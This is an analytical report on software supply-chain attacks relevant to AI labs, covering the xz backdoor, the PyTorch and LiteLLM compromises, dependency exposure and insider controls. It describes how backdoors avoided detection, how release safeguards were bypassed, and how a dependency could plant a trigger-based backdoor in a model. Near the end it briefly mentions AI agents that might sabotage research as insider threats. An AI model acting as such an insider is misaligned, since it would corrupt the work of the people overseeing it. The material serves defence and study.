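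The finished library made further checks whenever a program loaded it. It acted only if the program was the OpenSSH login service, and it stayed inactive if it detected certain debugging tools or a setting suggesting that someone had started the service from a terminal. If these checks passed, it waited for the service to look up the function that checks a type of cryptographic key during login, then substituted its own code.

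From then on, every login attempt with such a key passed through the attacker's code. Most attempts went on to the normal check, but if one carried a command signed with the attacker's private key, the backdoor ran the command. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2024) points out that, unlike a login, the command left no record. Only the holder of the private key could use the backdoor, so other criminals could not take it over. A defender who probed an infected server from outside would have found it working normally, though a little slowly.

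### A delay of half a second

Freund was working on the performance of his own computer when he noticed a program using more processor time than it should, according to The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* (2024). The program was the SSH login service on a machine running Debian's unstable version. When he timed a login attempt by a nonexistent user, the server took 0.299 seconds to reject it with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one. He also remembered some odd Valgrind errors from the preceding weeks.

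Freund traced the extra time to liblzma, although there was no obvious reason for a login to spend so long in that library. The delay came from the backdoor searching through lists of function names in memory. He first assumed that someone had compromised Debian's package, then found that the xz project's own tarball contained a line missing from the public source. He reported the problem to Debian and to a private list for distributions' security teams, but not to the xz project, because one of its maintainers appeared to be responsible. In his public message, he wrote that he was "not a security researcher" and had not analysed much of the code.

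Chance played a large part in the discovery. If the backdoor's search had been more efficient, or Freund less curious, the backdoor might have reached the distributions' stable versions. But Freund could act on his suspicion because the source, the tarball and the build scripts were all public. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) who uses only one name, told The Intercept that Freund could find the backdoor before release only because the project was open. Investigators can also find backdoors in closed software, as FireEye did with SolarWinds, but it takes far more work.

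### How far it spread

The backdoor had been publicly available for 34 days when Freund announced it. It had reached the unstable and testing versions of Debian, and Red Hat's Fedora 40 beta and Rawhide, Fedora's development version. Some other distributions had the new xz but were not vulnerable to the attack on the login service. Arch Linux, for example, was not vulnerable because it does not modify OpenSSH to use the systemd library. Red Hat later wrote that the backdoor had affected "a very limited set of worldwide systems" and that it had seen no evidence of further tampering on them. It still reinstalled all its machines that had run the affected versions.

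Other distributions were similarly cautious, because a build machine that has run a backdoored library might contaminate whatever it builds next. Debian stopped its builds and reinstalled its build machines from its stable version. Ubuntu delayed a beta release by a week and rebuilt all of its packages. In August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in at least 35 images on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-made Linux environments. Debian's developers chose to keep theirs online as historical records, arguing that nobody should be using such old development builds.

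FOSS Force (2026) wrote in July that there were still no confirmed reports of widespread exploitation. This is good evidence that the attacker did little damage, since few useful targets had installed the backdoored library. It is weaker evidence that the attacker never used the backdoor, because a command sent through it would have left no login record.

### What the record proves and what people infer from it

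The case against Jia Tan's account is strong. In his first statement, Collin said that Jia Tan had created and signed both backdoored tarballs. Solar Designer (2024) reposted the statement on 30 March in the mailing-list thread that Freund had started. Freund thought it less likely that someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, since Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists over several weeks. An intruder would have had to keep up that correspondence without the real owner noticing. Collin, who had worked with Jia Tan for two years, found no sign that anybody had forged the authorship of commits.

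Nobody has established who Jia Tan was, and Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, that investigators may never find out. Some people have looked for clues in the times and time zones attached to commits. Colomar (2024) tried this in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, but found a mistake in the analysis within two days. Some recent commits bore a time zone two hours ahead of universal time, apparently because Jia Tan had reapplied Collin's work with a setting that copied Collin's dates. Collin's notes give similarly ordinary explanations for other oddities. One commit that observers found suspicious was largely his own work, which Jia Tan had recorded under his name by agreement. Anyone can also set a false time zone on their own computer, so even a consistent pattern would prove little.

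The remaining evidence about who was responsible is the style of the operation. The security researcher Dave Aitel suggested that it fitted hackers whom analysts associate with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the agency that the US and British governments blamed for SolarWinds. Two years of patient work does suggest someone who was paid and could plan far ahead. But Molly, who thought the attack "abnormally sophisticated", saw no indication of whether a government, a criminal group or a single rogue developer was behind it.

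The XZ Utils project holds that more than one person was responsible, and in its list of authors it now attributes the backdoor to Jia Tan "and the team behind him". Collin dealt with Jia Tan privately for longer than anyone else is known to have, so his project's view deserves some weight, but he has not published the reasons for it. He announced an article on how the backdoor got into the releases and has written that it is taking much longer than he expected.

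Most observers believe that Kumar, Ens and the other accounts that applied pressure belonged to the attacker. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases. Open-source maintainers do receive rude messages from real strangers, but those strangers usually leave some trace elsewhere. Several of the accounts used Proton Mail, an encrypted email service that publishes the date on which each address's current key was created. The Intercept found that these dates fell on the day of the user's first message to the list or a few days earlier. Users can replace their keys, so the addresses may have been older. Whoever ran the accounts also pressed for exactly what the attacker needed, and lost interest after getting it. Molly thought this fitted the familiar use of fake accounts for manipulation, but allowed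 that it could be coincidence. The Jansen account has the closest tie to the attack, because its user supplied the feature that the backdoor used and then campaigned for the backdoored release.

The backdoor's build conditions show that it could infect servers and other machines running Debian, Fedora and related distributions. They do not reveal whose machines the attacker wanted to enter. Schneier on Security notes that nobody has seen the attacker send any code through the backdoor, and that it could have been used for almost anything, such as stealing encryption keys or installing other malware. The attacker may have infected many systems only to reach a few particular victims, as the SolarWinds attackers did.

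Two other events suggest plans beyond OpenSSH. In late February Jia Tan sabotaged the build's check for Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can access. A misplaced full stop made the check fail every time, so the build treated Landlock as unavailable. This weakened the xz command itself and did not affect the login service. On 20 March Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a joint maintainer of the xz code inside the Linux kernel. Cox sees no sign of bad intent on Collin's part, but the listing would have given Jia Tan a way to send changes to the kernel. It is unknown how the attacker meant to use either opening.

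### Trust earned by real work

Collin's notes are the best evidence of what Jia Tan did to deserve promotion, and they suggest a competent colleague who was sometimes stubborn. The notes cover the commits from December 2022 to March 2024, and the most common comment is just "OK". Jia Tan wrote tests, one of which led Collin to a bug when he reviewed it, and fixed a very old fault in the Windows version. At Collin's request, Jia Tan also worked on a large and difficult change that split the decompression code into a fast mode and a safe mode. Collin accepted some additions that he considered useless after arguing about them, and he had to fix mistakes in several others.

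Collin therefore judged Jia Tan's ability correctly. He may have been wrong to infer good intentions from good work, but he had little other evidence. The attacker had a strong reason to do the work well, since each sound patch made Collin more likely to grant release rights. Reviewing the early patches more carefully would have made Jia Tan look better, because they apparently contained no problems.

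An incident with version 5.4.5 shows how this trust affected the checking of releases. Before announcing that version, Collin noticed that the files in Jia Tan's tarball had the wrong owner numbers and permissions. The obvious explanation was that Jia Tan had typed the standard packaging command instead of the project's own. Jia Tan would not admit this, even though doing so would have ended the questions. Collin then built the tarball himself, compared its contents with Jia Tan's, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 might well have exposed the altered helper file. But Collin had compared the 5.4.5 tarballs because something looked wrong, and the project did not require this check for every release.

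The main difference from SolarWinds is that Jia Tan had permission to do nearly everything the attack required, including adding files without anyone's approval. The SolarWinds attackers had no right to be on the company's build server, so the company could in principle have kept them out with better passwords and network monitoring, or caught them by noticing an unauthorised program. The nearest equivalent to Jia Tan in model training is an engineer who is entitled to change the training code or publish checkpoints. Defences against intruders are not designed to stop such a person.

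The signatures also failed for different reasons. SolarWinds signed a program without knowing that it had been changed. The maintainer who put the backdoor in xz 5.6.0 also signed the tarball, so the signature was accurate evidence that a legitimate maintainer had approved it. Provenance attestations from the distributions would have been accurate too. Debian's could have correctly recorded that its build server compiled the official 5.6.0 tarball with the expected tools, because the tarball already contained the backdoor. Rebuilding the package elsewhere would have revealed a difference only if the second builder had started from the repository instead of the tarball.

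Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository instead of the release tarball on 28 March, and the operating system Haiku did the same two days later. This change prevents an attacker from hiding a script in the tarball. A maintainer could still put a similar script in the repository, but would have to hide it from anyone reading the project's recorded changes.

The cleanup was harder in one respect than removing an intruder's program, because Collin had to review everything Jia Tan had touched, including translations, old release tarballs and two related projects. The review showed that only eight commits contained the malicious files. Collin published a first draft of his notes in mid-April and the finished version on 29 May 2024, together with the first clean releases.

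## Compromised packages in the software used to build AI systems

AI developers install most of their tools from public package indexes. The main one for Python is the Python Package Index, or PyPI, where anyone can upload a package under an unused name. In December 2022 an attacker used this to attack PyTorch, a framework that many developers use to train models. PyTorch's nightly version, a test version published each day, depended on a package called torchtriton, which the project kept on its own server. The attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, and the standard installer installed that one instead. From 25 to 30 December, Linux users who installed the nightly version also got a program that sent files such as login keys to the attacker. PyTorch then renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI.

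That fix removed one vulnerability, which the attacker had exploited without needing to break into PyTorch's own systems. LiteLLM, another widely used Python package, is a better test of the remedies engineers adopted after SolarWinds and xz. Attackers compromised it twice in 2026, and its maintainers rebuilt their release process between the two attacks.

### March 2026: an upload around the pipeline

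LiteLLM, maintained by a company of the same name, lets a program call AI models from many providers in one format. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, puts LiteLLM's downloads at over 95 million a month. Developers mostly use it in applications built on trained models, not in training, but the machines that run it tend to hold keys to AI services and cloud accounts.

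LiteLLM's build pipeline included Trivy, a software security scanner that attackers had compromised. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list three weaknesses that let the damage spread. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to one exact version, so it ran the compromised one. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and Docker image registries, so the scanner could read them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise attributes the compromise to an access token exposed through Trivy.

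On 24 March the attackers used the stolen access to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that did not belong to LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file, which Python reads each time it starts, so the malware could run even when the user started a Python program that did not use LiteLLM.

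This aggressive design exposed the attack through a fault in the attackers' own code, as had happened with xz. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* describes how the .pth file accidentally made processes multiply until they crashed a machine at FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI. The attackers then tried to slow the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem as "not planned", while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

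Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, until PyPI quarantined them. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's analysis of PyPI data, which counted 46,996 downloads in a 46-minute window. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's figure is the most credible because it worked with PyPI on the removal. But Integrity360 also says FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, after the 40 minutes had ended. If that time is correct, the versions were available for longer and the download count is probably too low. LiteLLM's advice was more cautious than its estimate, warning anyone who had installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 UTC that they might be affected.

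In the March case, LiteLLM's maintainers reported that, on the initial evidence, the attackers had bypassed its build pipeline and uploaded the malicious packages directly to PyPI. They found no malicious code in the main branch of the repository. Although the pipeline had leaked the credential, this evidence does not support Cesarano and Monperrus's treatment of the case as a legitimate build that produced a malicious package.

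LiteLLM's public source code was clean, so anyone who compared it with the compromised package on PyPI could have found the extra code. The LiteLLM team later checked 20 earlier PyPI releases this way, and all matched. LiteLLM's official Docker image was safe because it pinned its dependencies to fixed versions, but Hnyk found that 88% of the packages that depend on LiteLLM had no pin that would have kept the bad versions out.

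### The rebuilt pipeline

LiteLLM replaced the exposed credentials, paused its releases and hired outside investigators. Six days after the attack, it published version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline. In its announcement, LiteLLM described separate environments for tests and security scans, and a separate repository for releases. It adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishing, which gives a publisher's automated workflow a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent password to steal. It also began signing its Docker images with Cosign, a Sigstore tool, and locked the images' version labels so that they can't be moved to different contents.

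Some of this work took longer. Dholakia and Jaffer wrote in *April Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM had "begun moving" to isolated environments. The company also planned to add SLSA provenance attestations.

These measures addressed the causes of the March attack well. A compromised scanner in the new pipeline should have found no permanent PyPI password, and an attacker who stole some other credential would have had trouble uploading a package directly. However, an attacker who could operate the new pipeline could publish a package through it without a permanent password or a direct upload.

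### October 2026: a malicious release from the project's own pipeline

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system through which AI agents proposed changes to code. The team noticed the mistake almost at once, removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled the master key.

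The agents needed access to GitHub, which hosts LiteLLM's code. The company had given the agents' platform a token from the account of the person who owned its GitHub organisation, with no added limits on what the token could do. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied this token, which gave control over all the company's repositories. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so sensitive changes required no further proof of identity.

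The attacker then created temporary branches (side copies of the code) in internal repositories and used them to run automated jobs that sent out any secrets the jobs could reach, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), this took place between 22:11 and 22:12 UTC, and the attacker deleted the records of the jobs minutes later.

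The attacker next targeted the release repository, whose workflow fetches LiteLLM's code, builds it and publishes the result. They first tried to get a change through the normal approval process, but this failed because so few people were allowed to approve changes. On 21 October they used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and made the change. The workflow now fetched its code from Berri-AI/litellm, a lookalike of the real BerriAI/litellm. The same trick could work on a training job that fetches its dataset or starting model by name from a public hub.

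A release still needed approval. Normally an engineer starts it and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. Earlier that week the company had relaxed the rule to get bug fixes out faster, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker held two engineers' tokens, and used one to start version 1.107.0 and the other to approve it. The pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version, which reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC and the Docker registries a few minutes later.

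Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. The Docker images stayed available for almost another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who had access to the registry hosting them.

The result of the LiteLLM attack resembled SolarWinds, but the attacker did not need an implant on the build server. They changed a setting and approved a release using the accounts of people authorized to do both. This is closer to what happened at xz, where Jia Tan spent more than two years earning similar authority. The LiteLLM attacker published a release eleven days after stealing that authority.

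### Why the new safeguards did not help

| Safeguard added after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| No permanent password for publishing to PyPI | The attacker published through the real pipeline |
| Separate repository for releases | The owner's token gave control of that repository too |
| Isolated environments for tests and scans | The attacker ran new jobs to collect secrets |
| Deletion of about 6,000 old branches | The attacker created new branches |
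| Signed Docker images | The pipeline signed the malicious release |
| Fixed version labels on Docker images | The attacker published a new version and left the old ones alone |

On the day of the attack, LiteLLM wrote that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". The company later warned that parts of this first report were inaccurate. The full analysis suggests that the controls were not independent, because they were mostly settings within one GitHub organisation and the attacker held its owner's token.

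The relaxed approval rule therefore mattered less than it first appears, because, as Jensen and Wang point out, the attacker could have used the owner's token to weaken or remove it. They believe the attacker used the two engineers' accounts because this looked less suspicious in the logs. Keeping the office device in the process would have forced the attacker to do something more conspicuous, which someone might have noticed. However, the attacker had already switched off the restrictions on the release repository that morning, and nobody stopped the release.

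A check outside LiteLLM's control would have been more likely to catch the attack. An outsider could have built version 1.107.0 from the real repository and compared the result with the published package. The two should have differed, because the attacker's code came from the lookalike repository. The owner's token also allowed the attacker to put the code in the real repository. The comparison would have missed it there, but anyone reading the public source could have seen it. A provenance attestation could also have exposed the switch if it named the source repository and somebody checked the name.

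A cruder defence is to install only releases that are at least a few days old. This would have worked both times, because outsiders found each malicious version within hours. After March, LiteLLM planned such a delay for the packages it depends on. A few days' delay would not have stopped the SolarWinds or xz backdoors, which went unnoticed for much longer.

### What LiteLLM changed next

During the October investigation, LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one account that it was confident the attacker had not reached. It also began cancelling all tokens for internal systems and outside services, including tokens it had no evidence the attacker had taken. Jensen and Wang say the incident strongly illustrates the risk of leaving a possibly exposed key in use.

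LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and later stopped using a stored key. Since LiteLLM version 1.111.0-dev.3, Cosign has tied each signature to the identity of the workflow that made it. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) reproduces December instructions for checking that an image's signature came from the release workflow on the main branch of LiteLLM's project-releaser repository.

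This protects users from signing-key theft, since the key is no longer stored. It would do less against a repeat of the October attack. If an attacker again took over the real release workflow and pointed it at a lookalike repository, the signature would still carry the right identity and pass the check. To prevent that, LiteLLM has to protect the workflow and the accounts that can change it.

LiteLLM also announced a private registry through which it will give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before making those fixes public. It said attackers can use AI agents to work out from a public fix how to exploit the flaw. This worry is reasonable, but it concerns accidental flaws in LiteLLM's code, and the registry would not by itself reveal a tampered release.

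### The mistralai release

Between the two LiteLLM attacks, on 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign that had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript, and two on PyPI. One of the two PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, which programs use to call the French company Mistral AI's models. The malware ran when a program loaded the package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the package, though few projects could do without most of their dependencies.

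### What the attackers wanted

In the PyTorch case and both LiteLLM cases, the malware collected credentials and other secrets. Trend Micro attributes the March attack to a group called TeamPCP, whose wider campaign affected several package indexes and developer tools and "did not specifically target AI infrastructure". LiteLLM was valuable to the group because its users keep many keys in one place. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of the group.

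The October attacker, whom nobody has publicly identified, did want access to AI. Inside LiteLLM's systems, they looked mainly for tokens to paid AI services. The malicious release then collected more credentials from users. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the security company Wiz that users downloaded the release about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models they could use. Wiz said this matched "LLMjacking", a known crime in which thieves run AI services on other people's accounts and leave them with the bill.

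A stolen login to the cloud account that pays for a model may also open the storage where a company keeps its training data or checkpoints. Singh (2026) reports in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the October malware included a backdoor as well as a credential stealer. On a machine used for training, the backdoor could let an attacker return and change the code or the weights.

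Neither LiteLLM's analysis of the October attack nor Martin's report mentions anyone using this access to alter a production model. The public accounts of these package attacks contain no confirmed case comparable to SolarWinds or xz, but that is weak evidence that it has never happened. Five days after the October release, Martin wrote that no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to it, although Wiz had already seen the attacker testing stolen logins. If companies don't report stolen accounts, they may not report an altered model either, especially when no customer has noticed anything wrong.

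Many victims would also have had no reason to check their models for tampering. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to replace their credentials, search for the malicious file and check which versions they had installed. This was good advice for theft, but a company could follow all of it without comparing its model weights with a trusted copy. The full extent of a theft can also take months to emerge. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious LiteLLM releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

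The attacks that become public are likely to be the ones that are easier to detect. The March malware crashed a computer, and both LiteLLM attackers released their malicious code to tens of thousands of people, some of whom inspect new packages professionally. Somebody who used a stolen login to alter one company's checkpoint would avoid that scrutiny, and the model could still behave normally in tests. Thieves who want free computing or credentials to sell would profit little from altering a model, so they probably did not try. An intelligence service might have better reasons to do it, and the SolarWinds attackers showed that such a service can stay hidden for more than a year.

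## Field studies of maintainers, contributors and dependencies

The xz attacker exploited a library that many Linux systems included and that one tired volunteer maintained. Labs also train models with open-source software, so an attacker could try the same approach against them. Its chance of success would depend on how much outside software a training system contains, who maintains that software and how they treat new contributors.

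### How much outside software an AI system contains

Cesarano and Monperrus studied the software behind a typical AI system. They listed the jobs the system has to do, such as managing training runs, storing models and answering users' requests, and had a language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as a lab's engineering blog, showed that somebody used it in production. They then traced the dependencies of the remaining 48 projects.

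The 48 projects list 4,664 packages as direct dependencies. Following the dependencies of those packages brings the total to 11,508, and the whole collection has about 392 million lines of code. The system's developers chose only the 48 projects, which contain 82.6 million of those lines. The dependencies contain nearly four times as much code.

These totals are rough. The 48 projects range from collecting data to serving customers, and 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code belong to general infrastructure such as monitoring tools, so a training cluster would not run all of it. Cesarano and Monperrus call their selection "representative rather than exhaustive". They left out graphics drivers, and they counted only direct dependencies for projects written in C and C++. This method could have missed the library that carried the xz backdoor, which is written in C and reached OpenSSH through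 another library.

Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, counted the dependencies of Python packages. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running and training language models, had 305 direct and transitive dependencies, compared with 14 for Requests, a popular package for fetching data from the web.

Any one of those 305 could do serious harm, because Python packages in the same program share its memory and can overwrite each other's variables. In one demonstration, a few lines in a dependency changed PyTorch's value of pi to 3.0 for the rest of the program. The same method can replace the function that computes a model's answers. Gao and colleagues give example code that returns an answer of the attacker's choice whenever a few pixels in an image have secret values. This code doesn't need the sensitive system calls or unexpected network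 traffic that security scanners often look for.

These examples are attacks on a model already in use. A dependency could presumably interfere with training in the same way, for instance by altering how the program measures errors. That would be worse in one respect, because the effect would stay in the weights after somebody removed the package.

### How many packages depend on one person

Cesarano and Monperrus did not count maintainers, but the blog Open Source Security (2025) did so for open-source software in general, using a catalogue of 11.8 million projects. About 7 million had a single maintainer, and the catalogue had no maintainer count for another 4 million. Many of these projects are obscure, so the blog also covered the roughly 13,000 JavaScript packages on npm with more than a million downloads that month. About half of these had one maintainer, but only one of the ten packages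 with over a billion downloads did.

Developers mostly train models in Python, but the author gives no figures for PyPI, the Python package index, and says only that other indexes show the same pattern. *Four ecosystems one vulnerability*, from getcommit.dev, covers PyPI, but only its 20 most downloaded packages, a small sample. It flags heavily used packages that a single account can publish, and reports that this weakness is widespread on PyPI, npm and Rust's main index. The site was demonstrating its own scoring tool. A single publishing account is also a different problem from a single maintainer, because a large team might use one account on purpose to leave fewer passwords for a thief to steal.

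Some widely used projects have no one working on them. *Weekend at Bernies* (2026) classified 5,874 critical code repositories and found 48.8% active, 20.2% dormant, 12.1% dead and the rest unclear. A dead project has no active maintainer to pressure into sharing control, but a stranger who offers to revive it may face little scrutiny.

These counts can mislead about individual projects. Collin was the only maintainer of xz before the attack. When the backdoored versions came out there were two, so a count would have made xz look safer, but the second maintainer, Jia Tan, was the attacker. Maintainers' circumstances may matter more than their number. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, which sells services for making open-source software more secure, 60% of maintainers were unpaid and 48% felt underappreciated. Collin was also unpaid when he accepted Jia Tan's help.

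### Attempts to repeat the xz takeover

In April 2024, soon after the xz backdoor was discovered, two open-source foundations warned that it was probably not an isolated case. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam, in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering*, describe a series of emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects. The emails came under different names but with overlapping GitHub-linked addresses. They urged the foundation to update a popular project to "address any critical vulnerabilities", without naming any, and asked it to make the sender a maintainer. The foundation gave none of these people access. Its staff noticed a similar pattern in two other JavaScript projects and informed CISA.

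The alert does not establish who sent the emails or what they would have done with access, and none of the three projects is a tool for training models. The attempts were cruder than the xz campaign, because the senders asked for authority after doing little work. The foundations' list of warning signs includes false urgency, endorsements from unknown accounts and unreadable files in proposed changes. Maintainers who watch for these signs might still miss a patient contributor who does good work and never complains.

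Many maintainers say the xz attack made them more careful, but mostly towards outsiders. Grams's *In the wake of the xz utils hack* reports on Tidelift's survey of more than 400 maintainers, 88% of whom already knew about the attack. Of those who knew, 66% said they now trusted changes from non-maintainers less or felt they had to vet them more carefully. Only 37% said the same about their co-maintainers, even though Jia Tan, who published the xz backdoor, was a co-maintainer. One respondent had recently added a maintainer to a security-critical package after looking at the person's past contributions, a check that Jia Tan had also passed. Another wanted more vetting but could not risk scaring contributors away.

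Gao and colleagues looked for signs of caution among developers in 549,635 issues and proposed code changes from 50 popular machine-learning projects and 302,033 from 50 popular Linux projects. They used one language model to find items that might mention a supply chain safeguard and a stronger one to identify the safeguard. Two researchers then checked a sample of 200 by hand and found that the method had caught 97.8% of the relevant items and that 78.9% of the items it flagged were relevant.

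The two communities both rarely discussed safeguards, and did so about equally often. Safeguards accounted for 1.40% of the discussion for PyTorch and 0.87% for Keras, another training framework. In 21 of the machine-learning projects, at least ten items concerned pinning dependencies to fixed versions, but usually because developers wanted their programs to keep working. Only two projects had at least ten items about setting up a vetting process.

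These percentages are a weak measure of caution. A large framework receives thousands of ordinary bug reports, which lower its percentage, and maintainers may discuss in private whom to trust. The PyTorch maintainers' response to two proposals is better evidence. A contributor suggested removing optional dependencies to reduce the risk of a supply chain attack, and the maintainers rejected both changes because they saw little value in them.

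### Exposure and the chance of attack

The counts and surveys measure exposure, meaning how many places an attacker could try and how well people guard them. They do not measure how many people attempt attacks, which projects those people choose or how often they succeed, although the chance of an attack also depends on these factors.

If each of the 11,508 packages has the same independent chance *p* of being hijacked in a year, the chance of at least one hijacking is 1 − (1 − *p*)^11,508. That is about 1.1% if *p* is one in a million and about 68% if *p* is one in ten thousand. Nobody knows which value of *p* is closer to the truth, so the dependency count alone can't establish the risk.

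About 900,000 people maintain npm's 4 million single-maintainer projects, so an attacker who takes over one person's account may gain several packages. To alter a model, a hijacked package also has to run somewhere that lets it affect the training, and the change has to survive the lab's tests.

### What a lab can control

A lab can check an employee's identity and work history before granting access, which Collin had no practical way to do with a volunteer. It can also require two people to approve each important change. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that Jia Tan published the backdoored version without other maintainers reviewing it first. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam advise projects to have a second developer review even a maintainer's changes "if possible", but projects often have no second developer.

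Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that several people authorise any change to a training dataset or to the filters that remove harmful data from it. They also recommend this rule for releasing a model to users, and an independent check that the released weights match the approved checkpoint.

A lab can go further by separating the right to change training code from the right to run it. One engineer writes the change, a second approves it, and a system that neither of them controls then starts the training job and accepts only approved code and data. A dishonest engineer would need an accomplice or have to fool a colleague.

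Exceptions weaken this protection. Engineers who can add data mid-run can bypass it, as can an administrator with the power to switch the rule off. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes faster, and days later an attacker used two stolen accounts to satisfy it. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need.

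Reviewers also have to recognise harmful changes. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that participants at an industry meeting thought people could infer the intent behind a change only from its outcome. A second reviewer may therefore catch a suspicious line of code but approve a harmful dataset that looks ordinary.

Labs have less control over the software they download, but they can pay for its upkeep, which could relieve the kind of strain that Collin was under. Microsoft, Google and Amazon fund Alpha-Omega, which pays for security work on critical open-source software. Tidelift found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. However, companies may prefer to fund projects that are already well run, so the money may not explain the whole difference.

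Labs can also lend staff and models. In June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits began a project with OpenAI to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week. Such help mainly removes accidental flaws, and it gives busy maintainers more outside changes to review.

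A lab can keep its own copies of the few dependencies that matter most and read every change before adopting it. It could not do this for all 11,508 packages, because one hour on each would take one person almost six working years, and new versions would keep arriving. A private copy also preserves any backdoor that was there when the lab made it.

A lab cannot vet the strangers who write this software. Participants at a US government meeting, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), wanted to know who had helped develop the software they used. But most of these developers have no contract with the lab and no reason to send it identity documents. Screening by nationality would not help much. Open Source Security, responding to a news story about the US Defense Department's reliance on a Russian developer's program, argued that Russian spies would pretend to be from somewhere else. Nobody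 has identified Jia Tan, whose case shows how hard it is to check who a developer really is.

### Insiders who alter a model

Published security plans for AI labs have mostly focused on theft. The best-known, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by the research organisation RAND, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work and defines five security levels. *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, summarises level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against insiders or advanced criminal groups, and level 5 as protection against a state that has made the lab a top target. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies similar levels to research ideas and is also mainly concerned with disclosure.

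Some protections against theft, such as limiting who can reach the weights, also hinder tampering. Others, such as blocking large transfers out of a data centre, would stop someone from copying the weights but not from changing the training data.

Banerjee and Aarne say that no equivalent of RAND's framework exists for integrity (keeping a model free from unauthorised changes). Others have started to address integrity. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who helped write the RAND report, includes "malicious modification" among the dangers. *Threat model*, part of a draft standard for Security Level 5, lists integrity as an objective and covers training inputs that an attacker could poison.

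Banerjee and Aarne rate tampering by insiders as "moderately likely" and think states are the most likely attackers, though a state may recruit an insider. Insiders have an advantage in post-training because most of the data is private and labs probably filter it less strictly than web text. Fear of prosecution may deter some insiders, but Banerjee and Aarne believe no court has tested whether the main US computer crime law covers employees who alter a model using access they legitimately have.

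These ratings are judgements, not frequencies, and few cases are public. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 report of an insider incident at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for interfering with a model's training.

### AI agents as contributors

*AI Insider Risk* defines a human insider as someone an organisation trusts with access to valuable things, and who abuses that trust in ways that could do harm. An AI agent that can change a lab's code has that kind of access. *Threat model* likewise treats models that might sabotage research as "a distinct form of insider threat".

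Agents have quickly become major contributors. Banerjee and Aarne cite reports from large technology companies that AI generated 25–30% of their new code. They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who said AI had written all of his contributions in December 2025. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs. These figures do not show how much of the AI-written code controls training or how carefully people review it.

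Open-source maintainers are also receiving more AI-written submissions. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of OpenSSF, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular project used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once. If each takes two to eight hours to check, 200 reports would take 400 to 1,600 hours. This workload could make a maintainer more willing to accept help from a stranger.

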